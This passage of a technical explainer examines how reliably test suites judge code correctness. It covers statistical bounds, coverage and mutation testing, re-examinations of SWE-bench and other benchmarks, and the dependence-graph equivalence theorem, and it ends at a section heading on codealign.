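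- **Restarting.** Ray and Thakkar warn that a classical confidence interval holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, and that stopping when the result looks good inflates the error rate. A run with no failures is more forgiving. The claim p ≤ 3/n becomes false only once n exceeds 3/p, and a program passes that many tests in a row less than 5% of the time, wherever the tester stops. Throwing away a failed run and starting again does break the bound. With twenty attempts at 300 tests each, a program with a 1% failure rate gets through at least once 63% of the time.
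- **Independence.** A fuzzer that makes each input by slightly altering the last one, or a program that keeps data between runs, can produce 300 passes that are worth far fewer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes situations in which an assessor who suspects such correlation gains nothing from further testing, even when no run fails.

Passing a hand-written test suite does not put a statistical bound on the code's failure rate, because the inputs, such as 0, 1, 10 and 1,000, were not sampled from a distribution. By comparison, passing five tests on randomly sampled inputs would show with 95% confidence that the code fails on less than about 45% of inputs from that distribution.

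Hand-picked tests can still be better than random ones. A programmer who knows that 32-bit products wrap may test n = 65,536 and immediately find that C is wrong. If a program is wrong only at n = 0, almost anyone would find the error, but a uniform random test would find it about once in four billion tries.

| Test inputs | A and B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 | pass | passes | passes |
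| 0, 1, 10, 1,000 and 65,536 | pass | fails | passes |
| twenty uniformly random inputs | pass | passes about once in a million suites | fails about once in 215 million suites |

A proof that covers part of the input space also greatly reduces the number of tests needed to bound the failure rate. Ray and Thakkar's tool uses an SMT solver to settle regions of the input space and tests random inputs only from the rest. In their geometric example, one solver query settles every input below 50, and the remaining inputs have a combined probability of 0.57%. If 300 random tests on those remaining inputs all pass, the overall failure rate is at most 1% of 0.57%, or about 0.006%. Random testing of the whole space would need more than 50,000 passes to reach the same bound.

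### Coverage and mutation testing

The number of passes is a poor measure of a hand-written suite, so testers use other measures, such as code coverage, which is how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of statements that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes, such as entering or leaving a loop, that at least one test produces. Low coverage is a clear warning because a test cannot reveal an error in code it never runs.

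The test generator that Rahman and colleagues used searches for inputs that raise coverage, and its suites reached 58% branch coverage on the human-written classes. A test cannot fail because of a branch it does not run, so the remaining 42% of branches can hide errors but cannot make a correct class fail. Their conclusion that these untested branches may make the pass rate an underestimate of correctness therefore seems backwards.

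A test suite with full coverage can still miss an error. The single test n = 1 executes every statement of R and both outcomes of its loop condition, so it achieves 100% statement and branch coverage of R. It also executes C's only statement, but C passes because its error depends on the size of a number, not on which line runs.

Coverage can help with E, but only if the tester measures it on E rather than on the reference, R. The four hand-picked tests cover R completely, so a coverage report on R shows no problem. A report on E would show that no test reaches `return 0`, and a reader could then ask why that line is there. Benchmarks that measure coverage on the reference, as Rahman and colleagues did, cannot detect extra branches that a model has added.

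Mutation testing instead measures how well the suite detects mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the reference, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the suite on all of them. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. For R, the tool might start the total at 1 instead of 0, subtract n instead of adding it, reduce n by 2 instead of 1, or stop the loop at 1 instead of 0. The tests at 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 catch all four. They still accept C, because C uses a different method from R and has a different kind of mistake. Mutation testing relies on the assumption that a suite that catches small mistakes will also catch other errors, and this example shows how that assumption can fail.

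The mutation score should also exclude mutants that behave the same as the reference, because no test can catch them. For example, changing R's loop condition from `n > 0` to `n != 0` makes no difference when `n` is unsigned. To compute the score exactly, the tool would have to recognise every such mutant, which is the undecidable problem that testing was supposed to avoid.

Benchmark developers sometimes run a smaller version of this check with more realistic faults. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark of 38 tasks whose developers injected two defects into each task, and the test suites caught all 76. The developers chose the defects to represent typical failures, so the result shows that the suites catch the kinds of error the developers had in mind. If the defects were instead a random sample of the errors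 that models make, the zero-failure bound would imply that the suites miss at most about 4% of such errors.

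## How often test suites accept wrong code and reject right code

To measure how often a test suite accepts wrong code, researchers need another way to tell that the code is wrong. When a reference program exists, the most direct way is to search for an allowed input on which the accepted program and the reference behave differently, since one such input proves that the suite accepted wrong code.

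### Searching for an input that separates two programs

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, use a language model for this search. Their method, ProbeGen, gives the model the source code of both programs and prompts it for inputs that might make their results differ. A harness runs both programs on these inputs and compares the results. If all the results match, they are passed back to the model, which generates new inputs. The model never has to predict a correct output, which is a source of error in writing ordinary unit tests.

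The search branches so that it does not pursue only one idea. In the main experiment, the model writes three independent first attempts and two follow-ups to each. It then extends each of those six follow-ups with one new attempt per round for two more rounds, for a total of at most 21 calls per program. In an earlier trial on 600 programs, extra rounds of feedback helped more than extra independent attempts.

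Many of the differences such a search finds do not matter. Two functions may treat −5 differently when the input is a number of students, or return a list of positions in different orders when the task never asked for an order. Allamanis and Yin therefore have a model judge, given the task description, whether each difference is significant. They checked a sample of the differences the model judged significant and agreed with 77.1% of them.

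ProbeGen was tested on about 10,000 solutions that various models wrote for LBPP, a set of Python problems with unit tests and reference solutions. It found a significant difference from the reference in 24.3% of the solutions that had passed every unit test. Correcting for the filter's mistakes lowers this to 18.7%.

That figure counts only the errors that ProbeGen found, and ProbeGen probably missed some. In 5.9% of the solutions that both checks could run, the unit tests failed but ProbeGen found no difference. The solutions were also unusually bad, and fewer than half passed the tests. To get varied mistakes, Allamanis and Yin had told the models to write as a "careless" or "incompetent" programmer, among other personas.

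The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how many of the programs tested were wrong. If ProbeGen found every error and the unit tests rejected no correct solution, the suites accepted about 13% of the wrong solutions. If the same suites graded a model that is right 90% of the time, and again missed 13% of the errors, about 1.4% of the accepted programs would be wrong. The real figure would probably be higher, because a good model's errors tend to be harder to catch.

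The rate also depends on which inputs are considered valid. Without the filter, ProbeGen would have rejected 43% of the accepted solutions. Hypothesis, a tool that generates random inputs from a function's declared types, rejected 72% of the accepted solutions it could run. Many of those rejections were wrong, because the types alone did not specify which values the function should handle.

Even people find it hard to judge whether some solutions are correct. One LBPP task asks for a function that counts how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case. One solution converts the whole text to lower case, which turns the Greek letters ΣΣ into σς, as the Unicode standard prescribes. Another converts each letter separately and gets σσ, so the two can return different counts. Allamanis and Yin note that this difference hardly matters in a student exercise but could matter in software for international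 use.

EvalPlus (2023) showed that popular benchmarks had too few tests. Its developers expanded the test suites of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, about 80-fold. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues report in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that roughly a third of the solutions that passed HumanEval's original tests failed the new ones. Other researchers then added tests to newer benchmarks. Amrollahi and colleagues describe a cycle in which models score near the maximum on a benchmark, someone finds errors that its tests miss and adds tests, and newer models make errors that the added tests miss. They conclude that benchmarks should also require machine-checked proofs.

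### Re-examining patches that passed

Much of the recent work concerns repository-level benchmarks, in which a model changes an existing project instead of writing a single function. The best known, SWE-bench, takes its tasks from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The harness runs tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the issue, plus older tests that check for new breakage. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset from which reviewers tried to exclude unfair tasks.

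The developers' fix serves as a reference patch, but a patch only has to resolve the issue, so it can behave differently from that fix and still be correct. This makes false accepts harder to count.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed, so they first ran all the tests in each project, which exposed errors in 7.8% of the patches. They then had a language model write tests that pass with either the agent's patch or the reference patch and fail with the other, and found a difference in 29.6% of cases.

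They inspected 77 of the patches that differed. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not make clear which behaviour was correct. One wrong patch changed a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that creates a point in the plane. If the user had switched off automatic evaluation, the function raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when there were none. The patch stopped these false errors by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so the function then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates, and no test in the suite caught this.

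Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of the accepted patches are wrong, counting every undecided case as right. Counting them all as wrong would raise the estimate to about 31%. Running every test in the project would have caught only half of the 22 wrong patches.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the test suites. A language model wrote tests for code around the fix that the existing tests did not run, then wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed and added tests to catch them. The new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches (19.8%) from the 30 best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. UTBoost, an earlier effort to add tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches, so a low count of false accepts may only mean that the search for them was limited.

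New tests can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues inspected the suites for all 500 tasks and found that 53 required code to match details of the reference patch. They corrected these suites before computing the 19.8% figure. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue asks Django, a web framework, to pass a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables must be strings, and 25 accepted patches fail when the password is an integer because they do not convert it. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention integer passwords, so whether the patches are wrong depends on whether integers are allowed.

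*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires stronger evidence before calling a patch wrong. A language-model agent turns the task description into a checklist, reads the patch, and writes tests for requirements that the patch seems to violate. Each test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution. A second agent then decides from the task description, without using the reference solution, whether the task requires what the test checks. This procedure rejected 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 accepted attempts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

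| Benchmark | Origin of the tests | Accepted attempts | Wrong on re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | the developers' original fix | 805 | 7.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | the developers' original fix, then human review | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | written for the benchmark | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SkillsBench | written for the benchmark | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Marathon | written for the benchmark | 28 | 53.6% |

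DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the rejected attempts, and the rate for the other four benchmarks together is 18.6%. DeepSWE's result is surprising because its developers wrote their own tests to avoid the weak ones that come with old bug fixes. In one DeepSWE task, a test checks that a compressed file is shorter than another one but never decompresses it. One model's patch cut off the end of the file when it was too long, which passed the test but left the compressed file invalid.

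A language model makes the final judgement in this procedure, and it is hard to tell a violated requirement from an ambiguous one. Yao and colleagues also tried a variant that takes less compute by reusing the tests written for one attempt on all the other attempts at the same task. On three of the benchmarks, this variant rejected 1,863 attempts, but the full procedure had rejected only 49.2% of those. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

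On SWE-bench Verified alone, these methods gave estimates of 11%, 19.8% and 7.6% for the share of wrong patches, though the agents and standards of proof differed. The 19.8% is probably too high, because the SWE-ABS tests take their expected behaviour from the reference patch. When Yao and colleagues ran SWE-ABS on three other benchmarks, their own procedure confirmed only about half of its rejections. The 7.6% may be too low, because it counts only errors that an agent could demonstrate within three rounds of writing tests.

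Another way to test a benchmark's checkers is to give them outputs known to be bad. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the checkers for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, accepted a deliberately corrupted output. In τ²-bench, another agent benchmark, the checks for 24 of 146 tasks compare the final state of a database, and that comparison accepted an agent that had done nothing.

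METR (2026), an AI evaluation group, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest whether they would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and reported that the maintainers would reject many of the patches. Maintainers also care about style and readability, so a rejection is weaker evidence of wrong behaviour than a failing test.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI, which had organised the human review behind SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

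- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue left open.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the issue did not mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test of its behaviour runs. The description of a SymPy task covers one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three, and models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

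The audit covered only the tasks that were hardest for o3, so the 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group, has called the error rate of SWE-bench Verified relatively low, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Models have since solved most of the 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 on September 1, 2026. That leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. To do that, it had to match details that the issues do not state.

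A model can sometimes infer such details from the surrounding code, but it may also remember them. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had introduced the `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1. The tests required that parameter, although it was not requested in the issue. Overly strict tests can therefore favour models that have seen the answer.

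*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined whole benchmarks for overly strict tests. Two language models checked each task's description and tests, and the method flagged a task only if both classified its tests as too strict. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks already classified using human audits and agents' results, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the others.

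Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by having a model loosen the tests flagged as too strict and rerunning the patches that had failed. The unfixed code still had to fail the loosened tests, and the reference patch still had to pass them. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests. But looser tests also let more wrong patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected were incomplete fixes. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

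Counting all of these patches as solved would raise each of the top 30 entries by 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered the scores of a top 30 by 14.6 points on average. Errors of similar size in opposite directions partly cancel in an agent's overall score, so the score may be roughly right while many verdicts on individual patches are wrong.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing Pro too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken, with overly strict tests among the main problems. Human reviewers judged the tests too weak in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's automated review.

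A false reject is harder to prove than a false accept, because a failing patch may be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 training tasks in which each claimed false reject needed a concrete example. For every suspicious test, an agent wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference in the disputed detail, then ran the tests to see whether they rejected it. A model still had to judge whether the alternative was reasonable. The auditors tried to repair flawed tasks, mostly by adding the missing requirement to the description, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

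False rejects are also easily mistaken for model errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the checks of a suite for reviving old software, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. The suite's developers had first blamed the model in all but one case. False rejects may dominate this count partly because developers usually investigate unexpected failures but not unexpected passes.

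### When the reference fails its own tests

Some of ExeBench's false rejects can be identified without judgement because the rejected code is the reference solution itself. In the part of the test set built from real code, Dramko and colleagues excluded about 16% of the functions from the *Idioms* experiments because the originals did not compile with the supplied dependencies or failed at least one test. The other part relies on definitions that ExeBench's developers generated automatically. The developers of SLaDe, another neural decompiler, found that about 44% of the reference solutions across both parts fail.

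When an original function fails its own tests, the failure is a false reject, because every program is equivalent to itself. If evaluators kept all the functions in ExeBench, a decompiler that always returned the original source would score only about 56%. Pass rates on ExeBench are therefore comparable only if the evaluators excluded the same functions.

### Three causes of disagreement

A suite accepts wrong code when no test uses an input that exposes the error. Amrollahi and colleagues give an example from human-written code, a SymPy function that generates derangements (rearrangements of a list that leave no element in its original place). The function mistakenly compared each rearrangement with the sorted list instead of the original list. These two lists are the same when the original is already sorted, and SymPy's tests accepted the faulty function.

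Missing test inputs are as much a problem for behaviour preservation as for open-ended coding tasks, but they are easier to add when there is a reference program, because running it on a new allowed input gives the expected output. In an open-ended task, somebody first has to decide what the output should be.

A test suite with a wrong expected output rejects correct programs and may accept a program that contains the same mistake. Tests of behaviour preservation should not have this problem, because the reference program supplies the expected outputs, but the ExeBench failures suggest that some recorded outputs do not match what the function does in the evaluator's setup. ProbeGen avoids the problem by running the reference and the candidate side by side on every input.

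Tests can reject right code because they require details the task never states, which mainly happens in open-ended tasks. One Django issue is about a date field that should not crash when someone enters a huge year, but it does not specify what the field should return. The test requires the string "0-0-0", so Aggarwal and Hu count it as too strict. If the task were to preserve the behaviour of the fixed code, a candidate would have to return "0-0-0" to be correct. When the task is to preserve behaviour, this problem remains only where a harness requires something that is not behaviour, such as a particular function name.

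By the same reasoning, most of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge would count as false accepts if the task were to reproduce the reference patch's behaviour, as long as the inputs on which they differ from it are allowed. The error rates from SWE-bench therefore do not carry over to neural decompilation, where fewer rejections should be unfair and more differences in behaviour should be real errors.

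## Why programs with the same dependency graph behave the same

Two programs have the same dependency graph if they perform the same operations and connect them in the same way. *On the Adequacy of Program Dependence Graphs for Representing Programs* (Horwitz, Prins and Reps, 1988) proves that such programs behave the same on every input, at least in a small programming language. A check can therefore be sound without running any tests, by building a graph for each program and accepting the candidate if the graphs match.

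Compilers used these graphs before anyone had proved the theorem. Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren (1987) described a graph that shows how values pass between a program's operations and which conditions decide whether an operation runs. A compiler can use it to find operations it can safely reorder or run in parallel. In *Integrating Noninterfering Versions of Programs*, Horwitz, Prins and Reps proposed a tool that merges two edited copies of a program. The tool combines the copies' graphs and writes a new program from the merged graph. Several programs can have the same graph, so the tool is reliable only if all of them behave the same.

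### Building the graph for R

The theorem's language has assignments, `if` statements, `while` loops and a single `end` statement, which comes last and names the variables whose final values matter. Expressions contain only constants and scalar variables, which hold one value each, so there are no arrays or pointers. In this language, the summing function R looks like this:

```
program R
    s := 0;
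    while n > 0 do
        s := s + n;
        n := n - 1
    od
end(s)
```

The graph has an entry node and one node each for the three assignments, the loop condition, the initial value of `n` (because R reads `n` before assigning to it) and the final use of `s`. Four kinds of edge connect these seven nodes.

A control edge leads from a condition to each statement whose execution it decides. In a language with only `if` and `while`, these edges follow the nesting of the code. The loop condition has a control edge to each statement in the loop body, and the entry node has one to each statement outside the loop.

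A data edge leads from an assignment to any place that may read the value it stored. "May" means that some path through the program connects the two without passing another assignment to the same variable. For example, `s := 0` has a data edge to `s := s + n`, which reads the 0 in the first iteration. It also has one to the final use of `s`, because the loop does not run when `n` is 0.

Some data edges are loop-carried, meaning the value passes from one iteration of the loop to a later one. R's loop computes a new `n` at the end of each iteration and uses it in the next.

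An ordering edge connects two assignments to the same variable if some node may read the value of either. It points from the earlier assignment in the text to the later one. Assignments in opposite branches of an `if` statement don't need this edge, because only one of them runs.

| Kind of edge | Edges in R's graph |
|---|---|
| Control | entry → `s := 0`; entry → `n > 0`; `n > 0` → `s := s + n`; `n > 0` → `n := n - 1` |
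| Data | initial `n` → `n > 0`; initial `n` → `s := s + n`; initial `n` → `n := n - 1`; `s := 0` → `s := s + n`; `s := 0` → final `s`; `s := s + n` → final `s` |
| Loop-carried data | `s := s + n` → itself; `n := n - 1` → `n > 0`; `n := n - 1` → `s := s + n`; `n := n - 1` → itself |
| Ordering | `s := 0` → `s := s + n`, twice, because both `s := s + n` and the final use may read either value |

Horwitz and colleagues report that leaving out any kind of edge would let programs with different behaviour share a graph. A short program, adapted from their example of what goes wrong when a tool merges programs as text, shows why the ordering edges are necessary:

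```
if a > 0 then m := 5 fi;
if b > 0 then m := 7 fi;
y := m
```

If `a` and `b` are both positive, `y` ends up as 7, or as 5 if the first two lines are swapped. Both versions have the same control and data edges, since `y := m` may read either value of `m` in both. Only the direction of the ordering edge between `m := 5` and `m := 7` differs.

A slightly longer example shows why loop-carried edges need a label of their own:

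```
x := 0; y := 0;
while n > 0 do
    if n = 1 then x := 1 fi;
    y := x;
    n := n - 1
od
```

For every positive `n`, this program ends with `y` equal to 1. If `y := x` moves to the start of the loop body, `y` ends as 0, because the last iteration reads `x` just before it changes. Both versions have a data edge from `x := 1` to `y := x`. In the original, the value can reach `y := x` within the same iteration, but after the move it can only do so in a later one. Without the label, the two graphs would be identical.

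### The theorem and its proof

Horwitz and colleagues prove that programs with isomorphic graphs are strongly equivalent. Two programs are strongly equivalent if, from any starting state, either both diverge or both halt with the same final values for all variables. A program diverges if it runs forever or stops abnormally, for example by dividing by zero. The final state includes only the variables named in the `end` statement. With $G_P$ and $G_Q$ for the graphs of programs P and Q, the theorem is

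$$G_P \cong G_Q \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ and } Q \text{ are strongly equivalent.}$$

The symbol ≅ means that the graphs are isomorphic: each node in one matches a node in the other with the same text, and each edge matches an edge of the same kind between the corresponding nodes. Since programs with isomorphic graphs behave the same, programs that behave differently must have different graphs. Variant C, which multiplies before it divides, therefore cannot have R's graph.

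Reps and Yang (1988), in *The Semantics of Program Slicing*, prove a stronger version. If P halts from some starting state, Q also halts from that state, and every pair of matching nodes produces the same sequence of values. When R runs on 3, `s := s + n` produces 3, 5 and 6, and `n := n - 1` produces 2, 1 and 0. The matching statements in any program with R's graph produce the same sequences on that input.

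The proof works up from small pieces of the program to large ones. A piece may be a single assignment, a loop, or a whole list of statements. Reps and Yang show that if two matching pieces start with the same values for the variables they take from outside, they produce the same values and pass on the same results.

Matching assignments produce the same result because they evaluate the same expression on the same values. In an `if` statement, the two conditions have the same value, so both programs take the same branch. In a `while` loop, the conditions have the same value at the start of each iteration, and the bodies then produce the same values for the next one. Both loops therefore stop after the same number of iterations.

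Lists of statements take more work because the two programs may order them differently. Suppose a statement reads `x`, and the last assignment to `x` before it in P is *a*. The reader would get the wrong value in Q if another assignment to `x`, called *b*, came between *a* and the reader. Q's graph would then contain a data edge from *b* to the reader and an ordering edge from *a* to *b*. P's graph is isomorphic to Q's, so it would contain the same two edges. Then *b* would also come between *a* and the reader in P, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is the last assignment to `x` before the reader.

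The proof requires `s + n` to give the same result whenever `s` and `n` are the same, but it does not use the fact that `+` adds. The same is true of the other operators, so the theorem holds for 32-bit integers that wrap round as well as for mathematical integers of any size.

Later researchers explained the result differently, by treating the graph itself as a program. *The Semantics of Program Dependence* (Cartwright and Felleisen, 1989) describes graphs in which an assignment passes its value directly to the nodes that use it, instead of writing to a shared memory. If every program behaves the same as its own graph, two programs with the same graph must behave the same as each other.

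This explanation works only when the programs finish normally. Cartwright and Felleisen consider the program `y := 1; x := e; x := 2`, where computing `e` never succeeds. Running it line by line gives no result, but running it as a graph gives `y` = 1 and `x` = 2, because no node needs the value of `e`. Ramalingam and Reps (2010), in *Semantics of program representation graphs*, found that a related kind of graph also agrees with the program whenever the program terminates normally, and may give a result when the program does not. So this argument shows only that P and Q agree when both finish. The proof by Horwitz and colleagues is still needed to show that if one finishes, so does the other.

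Ito (2018), in *Semantical Equivalence of the Control Flow Graph and the Program Dependence Graph*, also runs the graph as a program and lets a node run as soon as its incoming edges allow, so one graph can run in many orders. If two assignments supply the same node and no edge orders them, the result may depend on which ran last. Ito identifies three conditions under which all finite runs from the same starting point end in the same state, one of which requires an ordering edge between two such assignments.

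### SSA form and graphs without variable names

The 1988 theorem is of limited use for judging generated code because the graph's nodes contain variable names. Variant A is R with different names and a `for` loop. The loop does not change the graph, but `total := total + count` differs in text from `s := s + n`, so the graphs do not match. According to Reps and Yang, programs with isomorphic graphs differ only in the order of their statements.

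Static single assignment form, or SSA form, solves this problem. It is a rewriting of a program in which each variable is assigned at one place only. R assigns to `s` in two places, so its SSA form uses separate variables for the two results, and a third for whichever of them is current:

```
s0 = 0
loop:
    s1 = φ(s0, s2)
    n1 = φ(n0, n2)
    if n1 is 0, leave the loop
    s2 = s1 + n1
    n2 = n1 - 1
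    go back to loop
return s1
```

Here `n0` is the parameter. The φ (phi) instructions choose a value where two paths meet. The first one gives `s0` when the program first enters the loop and `s2` when it comes back from the end of the loop body. If R runs on 2, `s1` is 0, then 2, then 3, and the function returns 3. "Static" refers to the program's text, where each variable has one assignment, although that assignment may run many times.

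In SSA form, every use of a variable gets its value from exactly one assignment. An edge from that assignment to the use therefore gives all the information that the variable's name did, so a comparison can ignore names. It only has to match the parameters of the two functions, which it can do by position.

In 1989, Yang, Horwitz and Reps combined SSA form with the dependency graph. Horwitz and Reps describe the resulting graph in *The Use of Program Dependence Graphs in Software Engineering*. It has φ nodes at the end of `if` statements, at the start of loops and just after them, and it needs no ordering edges. In the example that sets `m` to 5 or 7, the last φ node chooses between the new value 7 and whatever an earlier φ node chose. Swapping the two `if` statements changes the last φ node's new value to 5, so the data edges are enough to tell the programs apart.

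Yang, Horwitz and Reps also developed a method that matches individual nodes instead of whole graphs. It starts by grouping all nodes from both programs by operator. It then splits a group whenever two of its nodes have corresponding inputs from different groups, until no more splits are possible. A first pass uses the data edges, and a second uses the control edges. Nodes that end up in the same group have equivalent behaviour, meaning they produce the same sequence of values whenever both programs terminate normally.

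The four φ nodes at the start of the loops in R and A begin in a single group. The ones for `s` and `total` have the constant 0 as their first input, while the ones for `n` and `count` have the parameter, so the group splits into two pairs. Every group then contains one node of R and its counterpart in A.

The method assumes that similar nodes are equivalent until it finds a reason to separate them. Loops make this necessary. In R, `s1` and `s2` depend on each other, so a method that first had to prove the inputs equivalent could never start. The assumption is safe because the values at the start of the first iteration match, and if the values match in one iteration, they also match in the next.

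The new method can find matching behaviour in programs that differ in more than their variable names. Horwitz and Reps describe a program that sets a circle's radius to 3, changes it to 4 if a debugging option is on, and then prints the area. A second version chooses between 4 and 3 in the two branches of one `if` statement, and renames the variable that holds π. Comparing the older graphs would mark the printed area as possibly different, but the new method correctly marks it as the same. It also correctly marks the two assignments of 3 as different, since the first version always runs that assignment and the second runs it only when the option is off.

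The merging tool had the same limitation. In *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, Yang, Horwitz and Reps describe two programmers editing a program. One changes how it computes a value without changing the value, and the other adds code that uses the value. The original tool reported a conflict between these edits. The new graphs let a merging tool accept some harmless rewrites of this kind.

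Both comparisons are fast. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for matching arbitrary unlabelled graphs, but the labels on a dependency graph make the problem much easier. Horwitz and Reps describe a test that walks backwards from a chosen result in both programs, in time proportional to the smaller of the two parts it examines. The grouping method takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the total number of nodes and edges in the graph.

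### Why equivalent programs can have different graphs

The theorem holds in only one direction, because equivalent programs can have different graphs. Some rewrites leave the graph unchanged. If R also counted its iterations with `c := c + 1`, that line could come before, between or after the other two lines of the loop body, because neither of them uses `c`. But `s := s + n` and `n := n - 1` cannot change places, because the loop would then add the numbers from n − 1 down to 0.

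| Change | Graph | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| swapping two statements that do not affect each other | same | same |
| renaming variables | same in SSA form | same |
| writing `2 * x` for `x + x` | different | same |
| replacing R's loop with B's formula | different | same |
| swapping the two statements in R's loop body | different | different |

Replacing `x + x` with `2 * x` changes the graph because one node now multiplies instead of adding. The two nodes always produce the same value, but proving that requires a law of arithmetic, which neither the theorem nor the grouping method uses.

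Variant B differs from R much more. R's graph contains a cycle, because each running total depends on the previous one, while B has no loop. The stronger version of the theorem shows that programs with the same graph produce the same intermediate values. B therefore cannot have R's graph, because for n = 1,000 R's addition runs 1,000 times, while B does its arithmetic once. A graph match is thus evidence of much more than equivalence, and any program that reaches the right answer by a different method will fail to match.

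An unused statement, such as `t := n * n`, also adds a node and so changes the graph. A check can avoid this false reject by comparing only the nodes on which the result depends, directly or indirectly. This part of a program is called a slice. Reps and Yang prove that a slice produces the same values as the full program whenever the full program halts. However, the slice may halt when the program does not:

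```
x := 1;
while true do x := x + 1 od;
x := 0
```

The final value of `x` depends only on the last line, so the slice is `x := 0`, which halts, but the full program never does. A check that compares slices would accept the full program as equivalent to `x := 0`, which is a false accept if termination counts as behaviour. Ignoring unused code therefore reduces false rejects but weakens the guarantee.

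A designer can add rules so that a check treats `x + y` and `y + x` as the same, or `2 * x` and `x + x`. But no set of rules can remove every false reject without introducing false accepts, because a comparison of graphs always finishes and equivalence is undecidable when variables can hold integers of any size.

### Where the theorem stops

The theorem does not cover programs with pointers, arrays, procedure calls, unrestricted jumps or printing. Each of these can create a dependence that the graph does not show, and a missing edge can cause a false accept. Consider three lines of C:

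```c
*p = 1;
*q = 2;
y = *p;
```

Suppose a program runs `*p = 1; *q = 2; y = *p;`. If `p` and `q` point to the same place in memory, `y` ends up as 2, but swapping the first two statements makes it 1. A graph that treats `*p` and `*q` as separate variables has no edge between the two writes, so both versions have the same graph. Arrays cause the same problem, because `a[i]` and `a[j]` are the same element when `i` equals `j`. A sound check has to include an edge wherever two accesses might touch the same memory, but each unnecessary edge can make it reject a correct program. Checkers for real C code, such as codealign, have to make this trade-off.

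Printing creates a dependence that does not pass through any variable. Two print statements that use different variables have no edge between them, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged but changes the order of the output. Horwitz and Reps suggest treating each print statement as an assignment that appends text to a variable called `output`. Each print statement then depends on the one before it, and swapping two of them changes the graph.

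To handle procedure calls, a dependency graph needs extra nodes for the values passed into and out of each procedure. Horwitz and Reps describe a graph that links a program's procedures in this way, and show how to compare slices of it. In 1992 they knew of no such extension for the grouping method.

Jumps such as `goto` break the rule that control edges follow the nesting of the code. The earlier results that Ito reviews do not cover even a loop that tests its condition at the end. Ito's proof covers such loops and many less regular jumps, but a jump from an `if` statement back into the middle of a branch can produce a graph that fails the three conditions.

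Even within the theorem's language, strong equivalence treats a crash and an endless loop as the same outcome, although users would notice the difference. Suppose a program computes `x := 1 / z` and also contains an endless loop that does not involve `x` or `z`. The two parts are independent, so swapping them leaves the graph unchanged. When `z` is 0, the version that divides first crashes, and the other runs forever.

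## Checking dependency graphs on real C code with codealign

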